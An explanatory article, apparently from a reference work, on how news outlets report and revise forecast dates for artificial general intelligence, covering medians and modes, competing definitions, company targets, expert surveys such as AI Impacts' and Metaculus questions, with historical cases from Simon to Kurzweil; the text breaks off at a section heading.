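# How the news reports forecast dates for AGI, and how it reports their revision

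## What a forecast date for AGI says

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at most or all cognitive tasks. Researchers, company leaders and professional forecasters have long tried to estimate when it will arrive, and people in the field call these estimates timelines. Newspapers were already printing dates for human-like machines in the 1950s. They have printed many more since ChatGPT appeared in 2022, and most readers see them as a year in a headline.

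A forecast year such as 2030 is a very short summary of what a forecaster believes. She usually thinks AGI could arrive next year, is more likely to arrive a few years after that, and might arrive in the 2040s or never. She also has her own idea of what would count as AGI. How much of this readers learn depends on which parts the reporter includes.

### Median, mode and spread

Suppose that at the start of 2025 an invented forecaster divides her belief about the arrival of AGI in this way:

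| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in it | Chance that AGI has arrived by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5% | 5% |
| 2026 | 14% | 19% |
| 2027 | 21% | 40% |
| 2028 | 12% | 52% |
| 2029 | 8% | 60% |
| 2030 | 6% | 66% |
| 2031 to 2035 | 14% | 80% |
| 2036 to 2050 | 12% | 92% |
| Later or never | 8% | |

Her modal year, the most likely one, is 2027. Her median date, by which she thinks AGI has a 50% chance of having arrived, falls in 2028, because her cumulative probability is 40% at the end of 2027 and 52% at the end of 2028. The mode is earlier than the median because AGI could arrive decades from now but not before today, which gives her forecast a long tail of later dates. A mean date can't be calculated if the forecast includes a chance that AGI never arrives, because that outcome has no year to average.

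She thinks AGI is more likely to arrive in 2027 than in any other year, but she gives a 60% chance that it won't have arrived by the end of that year. The middle 80% of her probability distribution runs from 2026 to the late 2040s. A reporter could accurately summarize this forecast in several different headlines, but inaccurate headlines could look very similar.

| Headline | Does it match her belief? |
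|---|---|
| 2027 is the likeliest year for AGI, forecaster believes | Yes, though she gives that year only 21% |
| Forecaster sees even odds of AGI by the end of 2028 | Yes: 52% |
| No AGI by the end of 2027, forecaster thinks | Yes, as a bare probability: 60% |
| One chance in five that AGI comes after 2035 or never | Yes: 12% plus 8% |
| AGI will arrive in 2027, forecaster warns | No: she gives 79% against |
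| AGI likely by 2027 | No: 40% at most, and 19% if "by" means before the year begins |
| Forecaster rules out AGI before 2027 | No: 19% |

The headlines in the first and third rows would look like the views of two rival experts.

A forecast date can also move without the forecaster changing her mind. Suppose 2025 ends without AGI and she learns nothing else. She removes the 5% she had given that year, which leaves 95 points, half of which is 47.5. The years 2026 to 2028 hold 47 points, so her median moves from about the end of October 2028 to January 2029. That is a shift of less than three months, but in whole years the median goes from 2028 to 2029. Her modal year is still 2027. A reporter who compared the old mode, 2027, with the new median, 2029, would report a two-year delay.

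In January 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that several news outlets had made this kind of mistake, comparing its old modal year with a new figure of another type. In most of those articles the new figure was a model's output with median parameters. A forecasting model is a set of equations with uncertain inputs, or parameters, such as how fast AI systems improve and how good they must be before they can replace a programmer. The modeller can run it once with every input at its median value, or run it thousands of times with random inputs and take the median of the resulting dates. The two methods can give quite different dates. Suppose a model assumes that AGI requires solving two independent problems, each with an even chance of being solved by the end of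 2030. With both inputs at their medians, the output is 2030. But the chance that both problems have been solved by then is a half times a half, or 25%, so the median of many runs is later.

Modellers do not always accept their models' results, so the AI Futures Project publishes separate "all-things-considered" forecasts, in which its members adjust the model's output by judgement. In January 2026, member Eli Lifland's date for the full automation of coding was about a year and a half later than the model's, while his date for AGI was about a year and a half earlier.

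### The event behind the year

Mark Gubrud first used the term AGI in a 1997 paper, for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and could do almost any work that otherwise needs human intelligence. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Shane Legg independently coined it in 2001. Definitions have multiplied since. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) instead use the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult as the standard. They scored AI systems on ten abilities adapted from human intelligence tests, with AGI at 100%. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57% overall and 0% for storing long-term memories. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", from 2023, treat intelligence as a continuum, so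 there may be no particular day on which AGI arrives.

The choice of definition can move a forecast date for AGI by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116, 69 years later, for the "full automation of labor". A news story about AI overtaking people could have reported either date.

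It is also unclear what would prove that AGI had arrived. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought so too. The AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man gave a definition or a test, and the field has no generally accepted test. George Musser wrote that month in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that AGI came several years ago by some older definitions, while by others AI systems still lack essential faculties. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds the same problem in the dispute over a 2023 claim to have seen "sparks" of AGI, where the two sides largely agreed on what the model did but disagreed on whether it counted.

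Some critics would drop the term "AGI". Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, call it a vague signifier whose definitions mostly suit the people raising money to build it. This is a serious objection to any story that gives a year for "AGI" without defining it, because nobody could show such a forecast to be wrong. The objection applies less to forecasts that give a date for a specific event, as careful forecasters now tend to do.

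The AI Futures Project uses a series of milestones. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines the Automated Coder as AI that a company would lay off all its human software engineers to keep using for software engineering. The Superhuman AI Researcher is a higher bar, which *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) puts at roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI. The group's working definition of AGI is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, which is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI that is much better than the best humans at those tasks. A forecaster can have a different median date for each of the four milestones, and a headline writer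 can call any of them "human-level AI".

AGI's effects on the economy may come years after AGI itself. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages: a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; businesses then work it into products; and it later affects productivity, jobs or national security. Factories in the United States took up electric power two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. Software spreads much faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so the delay with electricity may be a poor guide to the delay with AGI. Still, a computer scientist who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

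Loss of human control is a further event, or several. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows AI closely, distinguishes the time when AI systems have taken over AI research, the "Point of No Return" after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, and the time when AI systems are visibly in charge. He thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher would lead quickly to the more powerful systems, which would put some of these dates close together. Hendrycks and colleagues leave the order more open, saying that AI that can start a pandemic or carry out AI research without people may come before or after AGI. A story that takes somebody's year for automated programming and prints it as the year in which machines seize control is reporting a different forecast.

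### Targets, conditions and scenarios

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced two internal goals: an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. These were targets, which a company can set without thinking it is likely to meet them. Altman added, "We may totally fail at this goal."

News stories reported the remark differently. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, in *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*, kept the word "goal" and quoted the caveat. A writer for The Information called the same dates a "very specific prediction". The headline of Rebecca Bellan's TechCrunch story, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028* (2025), contained no qualification. Asked on the livestream when AGI would happen, Altman had called the term "hugely overloaded"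 and offered the 2028 goal instead. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* quoted that answer under a headline that referred to "full-blown AGI researchers by 2028".

OpenAI later changed the target but kept the date, March 2028, so a reader who compared only the years would have missed the revision. The Decoder, in *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*, reported in 2026 that the company was backing away from fully autonomous research and now wrote of people and machines working in "tandem". In September 2026 OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached the intern goal and was making "strong progress" towards an automated researcher by March 2028, now one that works under human supervision. Fortune (2026) included the necessary qualification that OpenAI had met the intern goal by its own metrics.

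Other forecast dates are conditional. When Lifland and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, they added "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". The condition matters because the same post calls for a slowdown, and they would be glad if one made the forecast wrong. Mowshowitz makes the more general point that timelines get longer if companies or governments decide to hold back the pace. Suppose the invented forecaster's 52% for the end of 2028 holds only if nobody slows down, and she sees a 25% chance of a slowdown that would push AGI past that date. Her overall chance of AGI by then is 75% of 52%, or 39%, so 2028 is no longer her median.

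A scenario forecast is a detailed story of one possible future, with dates attached partly so that others can check it. *AI 2027* covered the years 2025 to 2027 this way, and *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) later compared its predictions for 2025 with events, one measure at a time. No author expects such a story to come true in full, since every added detail makes the complete sequence less probable. Readers therefore cannot infer the authors' odds from the year in the title. Sarma and colleagues compare scenarios to the contingencies that defence planners prepare for, which must be plausible and serious but need not be likely.

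### Who supplies the dates

Many of the dates in the news come from individual company leaders, scientists and professional forecasters, who differ in their knowledge, interests and recent accuracy. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, people with top records in predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it by less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd says he underestimated it too. His comparison is a reason not to dismiss every chief executive's date as hype, but it covers near-term progress, and people who forecast well over 18 months may not be as accurate about when AGI will arrive.

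Surveys gather the views of many experts, sometimes thousands, and can show how far they disagree, which a single figure hides. In a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which Sarma and colleagues cite, experts estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of them gave an 81% chance, and another quarter gave only 30%. In September 2026, as the AGI Society noted, OpenAI disclosed that an internal model had produced a proposed solution to one of these problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Survey results also depend on how questions are worded, and a small set of older predictions suggests that people tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years away regardless of when they are asked.

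Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus pool many users' probability estimates and update them continuously. On prediction markets such as Kalshi or Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents for a one-dollar contract implies about a 30% chance. Both need resolution criteria, written rules that decide when the answer is yes. Sarma and colleagues argue that checkable rules narrow the definition of AGI and so probably produce earlier dates than surveys with broader definitions. Markets also work less well over long periods, because a bet ties up the bettor's money until the question closes, few people trade, and a rich participant can move the price.

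### A checklist for a date in a story

1. Whose date is it? A chief executive, a panel of experts and a crowd of traders can all appear as "experts predict".
2. What milestone does it refer to? If the story has only the word "AGI", look for a definition in the original source.
3. Which statistic is it: a modal year, a median or one run of a model? It may also be a target or the setting of a scenario, and then it is not a forecast of this kind at all.
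4. What range goes with it? The chance of a much later arrival, or of none, is the part most easily lost.
5. On what condition does it hold? Look for "if current trends continue" or "unless companies slow down".
6. What did the same source give before, for the same milestone and in the same statistic? Without that earlier figure, "sooner" and "later" have no clear meaning.

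## Predicted dates in the press before ChatGPT, 1958 to 2021

### The perceptron and Simon's twenty years

On 8 July 1958 The New York Times reported on the perceptron, an early learning machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt was developing with US Navy funding. According to the story, the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. The story gave a deadline only for a first version that could read and write, which was due in about a year. Five days later the Times ran a second story, headlined "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself". Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning, Massive Computers Said George Harrison* describes the machine as a room-size grid of 400 light sensors for sorting images.

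Rosenblatt was hardly more cautious than the reporters. That summer, in *The Design of an Intelligent Automaton*, Rosenblatt (1958) announced that the world was "about to witness the birth" of a machine that could recognize its surroundings without human training. But the Times gave no year for a conscious machine, so readers never had a date to check its story against.

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, gave dates for narrow feats but not for human-level AI. Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) quotes a talk he wrote with his colleague Allen Newell, in which Simon said that there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create" and that in "a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. His ten-year forecasts included a computer becoming world chess champion, which took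 until 1997.

People far more often quote another of Simon's predictions, that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". RealClearHistory's *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020) dates it to 1965 and adds that Simon was "wrong of course". Muehlhauser went back to the original sources in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and dates the sentence to 1960, which moves Simon's deadline from 1985 to 1980.

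Muehlhauser also quotes the rest of Simon's paragraph, which is about comparative advantage. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still gains by leaving the typing to him, because her time is worth more in court. Simon likewise expected people to keep the jobs in which machines had the smallest advantage, such as driving earth-moving equipment or dealing with customers face to face. Muehlhauser concludes that Simon may not have meant human-level AI at all. That seems too generous, since people can have a comparative advantage even over machines that do everything better, and Simon's claim about what machines could do was false in 1980 and in 1985. The short quotation is more misleading about jobs, because Simon expected workers to be "somewhat less involved" in day-to-day work, while readers who see only that sentence will probably imagine mass replacement.

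Some forecasters were open about their uncertainty. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which meant it would arrive between about 1972 and 1989. His guess assumed this would happen within a century, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 he gave the date as 1978. By 1970 he had changed his estimate to about 1994, give or take ten years, for a machine far beyond any human intellect.

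### Life magazine and Marvin Minsky

The best-known date of the era comes from a Life magazine article about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Darrach (1970) quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT as saying that in three to eight years there would be a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being". It would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, and become a genius within months of starting to educate itself. Darrach checked this with other researchers. Many thought the timetable wishful and asked for 15 years, but he wrote that all of them expected such a machine. He also mentioned sceptics, most of them hardware engineers, who considered talk of computer autonomy "hoopla".

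Minsky denied having said it. Muehlhauser cites Pamela McCorduck's history of AI, which describes a long rebuttal by Minsky, and Daniel Crevier's, which mentions a letter denouncing the article. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky called the quotation "made up". The rest of the article also gives good reason to doubt the quotation. Darrach misspelled the name of the robot, Shakey, throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He described following the robot down a corridor at about four miles an hour, but Bert Raphael, one of the project's leaders, said that the team was changing computers during Darrach's visit and never gave him a demonstration.

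Still, Minsky's denial doesn't show what he believed in 1970. In the 1997 interview he recalled sharing John McCarthy's view that an intelligent system might take "from four to four hundred years". Muehlhauser found no record of McCarthy saying anything like this before 1977. In 1967 Minsky had written that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. So he was publicly optimistic, but the only dates he is known to have put in writing were much looser than "three to eight years".

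The quotation continued to circulate after the denial. The *Marvin Minsky* entry in Boys Who Cried AI, an online list of failed predictions, gives 1978 as his predicted year and Life as the source.

Darrach's sample of researchers was also unusually optimistic. In 1972 Donald Michie surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Only 27% expected human-level systems within 20 years, and 42% thought they would take more than 50. Other magazine writers had been more careful. In the Fortune story *Will the computer outwit man?*, Burck (1964) wrote of "the colossal job that remains to be done".

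### Kurzweil's two years

Published dates then became scarce. The collection of forecasts that Muehlhauser examined has only three individual predictions of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992. The AI boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that copied a specialist's decisions in one narrow area. A 1982 Fortune article opened by asking whether researchers were on the threshold of a breakthrough to genuine intelligence, but most of the article was about how hard it was to build even simple programs. Muehlhauser thinks the opening was just meant to draw readers in.

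The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought specific years back with predictions for two events. He expected a computer to pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that a judge could not tell it from a person in a typed conversation. The "Singularity" would follow in 2045, when he expected machine intelligence to be about a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence today. In February 2011 Time called 2045 "The Year Man Becomes Immortal" on its cover. The cover did not include his date for human-level machines, but Lev Grossman's article inside gave it separately, as the end of the 2020s at the latest.

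### Is human-level AI always 20 years away?

By the 2010s there were enough old predictions to study as a group. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a database that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had compiled for the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with advanced AI. Wang and Potter had searched the literature since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level machines.

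To compare the dates, Armstrong reduced each prediction to one year. He used the midpoint if a forecaster gave a range, and the year itself if a forecaster gave it a 50% chance. For a group of experts he used the median expert's date, so a survey of dozens of people could count for as much as one remark. He included forecasts of partial AI and of superintelligence without adjusting their dates. Reducing a forecast to one year discards the uncertainty that careful forecasters expressed. Under the midpoint rule, McCarthy's 1977 guess of "five to 500 years" would become about 252 years.

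Armstrong and Sotala found that 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions placed AI 16 to 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than non-experts, probably because forecasters get no feedback on earlier guesses about a machine that has never existed. They also tested the joke that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from dying, and rejected it because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

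The comparison of experts with non-experts turned out to rest on a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column headed "expert authority", which recorded how somebody had arrived at a prediction. As a result Kurzweil and Good each appeared in both groups, and the "experts" included Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the Life article. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecaster's field:

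| Forecasters | Predictions 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups do differ, though Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". Only roughly a third of the predictions placed AI about 20 years away, and this tendency was strongest among people who had chosen to work on AGI or write about the future.

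These are also the people most likely to publish a date. Muehlhauser sorted 65 individual forecasts from the collection and found that about 70% came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of 1990s futurists, and one blogger's interviews from 2011 and 2012. For *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, Katja Grace, who ran the research project AI Impacts, compared public statements with surveys of similar people and found that the surveys gave dates up to 23 years later. She attributed this to people seldom writing books about exciting things that won't happen for a while. Reporters who take their dates from books and interviews will therefore tend to print early ones.

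### The 2016 survey: 45 years or 122

A survey avoids that problem by asking people who had not planned to announce a date. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. The survey ran in May and June 2016. Each respondent gave three points on a curve of probability over time, for example the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

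Most respondents answered a question about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The average forecast gave it a 50% chance within 45 years and a 10% chance within nine. Others answered a question about the "full automation of labor", when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply. The forecast for this was a 50% chance within 122 years and a 10% chance within 20.

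These answers are inconsistent. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every job. The all-tasks date should therefore be the same as the all-jobs date or later, but it was 77 years earlier. Slow adoption by businesses can't explain the gap, because both questions asked only what would be possible. The respondents who got the jobs question had first considered specific occupations, such as truck driver and surgeon, which may have made full automation seem harder.

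A smaller change of wording also affected the answers. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports that researchers asked when the chance would reach 50% typically answered 40 years, while those asked for the chance within 40 years typically answered 30%. The all-tasks date also differed by where respondents had been undergraduates. It was 30 years away for those from Asia and 74 years away for those from North America. Grace and colleagues pointed out that a separate survey by Toby Walsh had produced similar dates, 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for roboticists. This is some evidence that the choice of experts mattered little, but Walsh had asked almost the same all-tasks question, so his survey couldn't show how much the wording mattered.

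*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* was the 16th most discussed academic article of 2017 by the tracking company Altmetric's count, according to the Centre for the Governance of AI's page on the paper. News stories reported different dates from it. New Scientist reported that AI would outperform people at every task around 2060, according to Responsible Intelligent Systems' *Yet another misguided prediction about AI* (2017). Elon Musk replied on Twitter that this would happen between 2030 and 2040.

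The Daily Mail printed both results under the headline *AI will outperform humans in all tasks in just 45 years* (2017), which continued with a warning that AI could take "EVERY job in the next century". The bullet points below included the 50% chances that the headline had left out, and gave 120 years instead of "the next century". InsideHook, an American lifestyle site, reported in the week of publication that AI had a 50% chance of outperforming people in "nearly every job within 45 years", which applied the all-tasks date to the jobs question. In August the same site promised "the exact moment AI will make you superfluous" in the subheading of *Machines Will Take Your Job in _____ Years* (2017), which gave about 120 years for the automation of all labour.

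Few readers would have learned that the 45-year and 122-year results conflicted. AI Impacts' *Media discussion of 2016 ESPAI* summarizes 23 stories and blog posts, and none of the summaries mentions the conflict. Tech Republic listed the two results as separate takeaways, as if machines would take every job 77 years after becoming able to do them all. The Register did report that the researchers disagreed widely. Alexander (2017) gave the clearest explanation in the blog post *SSC Journal Club*, writing that the two questions were basically the same and that such a gap made it hard to believe the experts had any firm opinion.

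Some writers also presented dates with even odds as if they were scheduled. The World Economic Forum's *This is when robots will start beating humans at every task* (2017) told readers not to expect a human behind the wheel of an 18-wheeler by 2027, the year in which AI was "slated" to take over. In the survey, 2027 was only the median date for truck driving.

One widely repeated example of the experts' unreliability came from misreading a question they had been asked. Robotics Law Journal (2017) reported that they had expected AI to win at the board game Go only in about 2027, and that Google's DeepMind had managed it in two years instead of 12. But the question was about a program that had trained on no more games than a top human plays. It mentioned DeepMind's AlphaGo, which had probably played a hundred million games against itself, compared with perhaps 50,000 in the career of the champion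 Lee Sedol. AI Impacts credits ZDNet with reporting the limit on training games.

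## Surveys, forecasting platforms and prediction markets as news sources since 2022

After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, reporters who wanted a date for AGI could increasingly get one from a group instead of a single expert. AI Impacts, a research project, repeated its 2016 survey of AI researchers in 2022 and 2023. The forecasting platform Metaculus had been collecting dates from its users since 2020, and traders could bet on AGI at Kalshi and Polymarket. A group forecast is in some ways more solid than one person's guess, but somebody has to combine hundreds of different opinions into a single year, and readers rarely find out how.

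### The survey behind "2047"

For the 2023 round, AI Impacts wrote to around 20,000 researchers, everyone it could reach who had recently published at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. It paid respondents $50, and 2,778 people (15%) replied. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its methods, the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views on the dangers of AI would not be especially likely to answer. The 2022 round had 738 respondents, from two of the same conferences. Researchers from the newly added venues gave similar answers to the rest, so the larger sample probably doesn't explain why the dates changed.

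A 15% response rate still leaves room for bias. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers who don't worry about AI had never opened the survey. AI Impacts replied that 95% of those who answered one question reached the end, and that people who had hardly thought about the social effects of very advanced AI gave the same median risk of human extinction as everyone else. This is a good answer for the risk estimates, but it offers little evidence about the dates. AI Impacts also found that researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were less likely to reply. They again gave earlier dates than others, so their lower response rate probably made the published date slightly too late.

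Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked the same two questions as in 2016, about machines that can do every task and machines that can do every occupation. These are the years in which the combined forecast reached 50%:

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The all-tasks date moved by one year in the six years before ChatGPT and by 13 years in the next survey. The all-jobs date moved 28 years later and then 48 years earlier, which is hard to explain as researchers steadily learning more. The two dates still contradicted each other, as they had in 2016. Among forecasts for narrower skills, 15 of the 18 tasks that had also been in the 2016 survey had later dates than before.

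The year 2047 combines answers to two versions of the question, because AI Impacts again asked half of the researchers for years and the other half for probabilities. The combined forecast reached 50% in 2040 with the first wording and in 2057 with the second. This 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year revision that news outlets reported.

The revision was still real. Even the 34-year answer was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. Grace and colleagues also compared people who had answered the first wording in each round, and the change was unlikely to be due to chance. The survey is therefore stronger evidence that researchers' expectations moved earlier, and weaker evidence for any particular year.

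### What the average hides

As in 2016, the published date comes from averaging all respondents' probabilities for each year. The average reaches 50% in 2047, but a typical researcher may not have thought the chance was 50% by then. If half the respondents had been certain that AI would arrive by 2047 and the other half certain that it wouldn't, the average for that year would still have been 50%.

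In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) re-examined the 2023 survey data on the question about automating all jobs, looking at the probability that each person's curve gave for 2080 and 2100. He found one large cluster near zero and another near certainty, so the published median date for full automation falls between two groups who disagree almost completely.

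Adamczewski also combined the answers to both questions, since they are nearly the same question, and used the median respondent instead of the average. The results differ a great deal from the published ones:

| Forecast from the 2023 survey | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, averaged | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every occupation, averaged | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
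| Both questions, median respondent | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His own run of the averaging method gives 2110 for every occupation, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

Replacing 2047 with 2073 in headlines would be a mistake. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence that combining the questions is an improvement, and very low confidence in his choice of the median over the average. He more strongly recommends not quoting a single year. He suggests writing instead that surveyed experts think full automation is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 but will probably (80%) be feasible by 2103. This wording still leaves out the disagreement among individual experts, a quarter of whom gave less than a 1% chance by 2048, while another quarter gave more than 60%.

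The graph in the published paper can mislead readers about this disagreement. The narrow band around the curve is a 95% confidence interval, which shows how precisely the survey measured the average opinion. That precision depends on the number of respondents. The band is thinner for 2023 than for 2022, but as Grace and colleagues explain in their caption, the surveyed researchers had not moved closer to agreement. A band containing 95% of the individual forecasts would have covered almost the whole graph.

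### 2047 in news stories

The first version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* came out in January 2024. VentureBeat put the 50% chance in its headline and gave both 2047 and 2116 in the story, along with the dates from the 2022 survey. It also said the range of views could be broad. But its explanation of the two milestones was confused. It presented the question's definition of high-level machine intelligence as a finding, writing that respondents "replied" that it would be achieved when machines could do each task better and more cheaply.

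In September 2024, TIME (2024) chose a figure from the early end of the distribution, reporting a 10% chance that machines could outperform people "in almost every task by 2027", provided that science kept progressing smoothly. The probability and the condition are correct, but the survey question was about every task, and "almost" makes the milestone easier to reach. A reader might reasonably think that AI had met this weaker standard while some of the hardest tasks remained.

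The journal version appeared in October 2025 and brought the same results back into the news. The PYMNTS headline, *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*, left out the 50% probability, although "could" gives some sense of the uncertainty. A heading further down described human-level AI as coming "decades earlier than expected", but the 2047 date had moved by 13 years, and only the all-jobs date had moved by decades. The researchers had answered the survey in October 2023, two years before the journal published their forecasts, so the story could not show what they thought at the end of 2025.

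Academic writers also quote the survey selectively. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited it, and seven gave a date for at least one of the two milestones. Six of those gave only the all-tasks date, and the other gave both. *The Ghost in the Goalpost*, an essay from February 2026, misstated the researchers' median year as "approximately 2040".

Reporters could have found both omitted facts without opening the paper. AI Impacts, which organised the survey, reported in a short illustrated summary that the two questions "got very different answers" and that individuals "disagreed a lot".

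The problem of old answers got worse with the next round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published 21 months later, in September 2026. The report, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, is subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Anyone who repeats "sooner" should say that the comparison is with earlier rounds and that the opinions date from 2024. Todd scored the forecasts of the following period and found that AI progress had outrun most experts' expectations, so the same researchers might well have given earlier dates by the time the results came out.

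### Two Metaculus questions

Metaculus avoids this delay because its users can change their forecasts at any time. Users don't stake money. Each one spreads probability over possible dates, and the site combines their latest forecasts into one distribution, with more weight on recent ones. The community median is the date by which the cumulative probability in that distribution reaches 50%.

The site has two main questions about AGI, and people often confuse them. A user listed as Anthony (2020) opened the first in January 2020. It asks when somebody will devise, test and publicly announce a "weakly general" AI system. The question's text, copied from Metaculus (2023), cites wide disagreement in expert surveys as the reason for asking. In one survey, half of the researchers gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, while a fifth thought the chance wouldn't reach 50% until 2100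 or later.

To count as weakly general, a single system must pass a Turing test in text, do well on a test of common-sense reading and on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, and learn a difficult Atari game from limited play. The second question, on the first "general" AI system, opened in August 2020 and sets a much higher standard. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a play-money market that copies the question's rules, describes a two-hour Turing test in which participants can exchange text, images and audio files and judges try to expose the machine. The system must also be able to direct a robot to assemble a complicated model car from written instructions.

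A system could match people at every cognitive task, and so meet most definitions of AGI, but still fail this question because it couldn't use a robot to put the car together. The first question has the opposite weakness, since a system could meet its four conditions and still be far worse than people at most jobs. Both questions also require a public announcement, so a system that a company keeps to itself doesn't count.

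When the general AI question was new, in 2020, its median was around 2060, according to a chart in *The Five-Year Mirage* (2026), a newsletter issue about AGI dates. The steepest falls came around the launch of ChatGPT and during 2023. By 22 February 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of April 2030. Two months earlier, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* had stood at December 2026. Both dates then moved later, as saved pages show:

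| Date of page | Weakly general AI | General AI | Page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 December 2024 | 11 December 2026 | | Metaculus |
| 22 February 2025 | | 4 April 2030 | Metaculus |
| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | | Metaculus |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | | Metaculus |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 | Anthony |
| About March 2026 | 11 April 2028 | August 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| 15 March 2026 | | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |

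Longterm Wiki, a reference site, keeps copies of Metaculus pages. Over about 15 months, the median forecast date for weakly general AI moved 16 months later, so the event stayed roughly two years away. The median date for general AI moved more than three years later between February and October 2025, then moved almost a year earlier.

The uncertainty also grew. In February 2025 the middle half of the general AI distribution ran from October 2026 to April 2038. In October it ran from October 2028 to June 2045, a range five years wider. A reporter who wrote only that the median had slipped from 2030 to 2033 would have left out the increase in uncertainty.

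### Is the Metaculus date 2031 or 2033?

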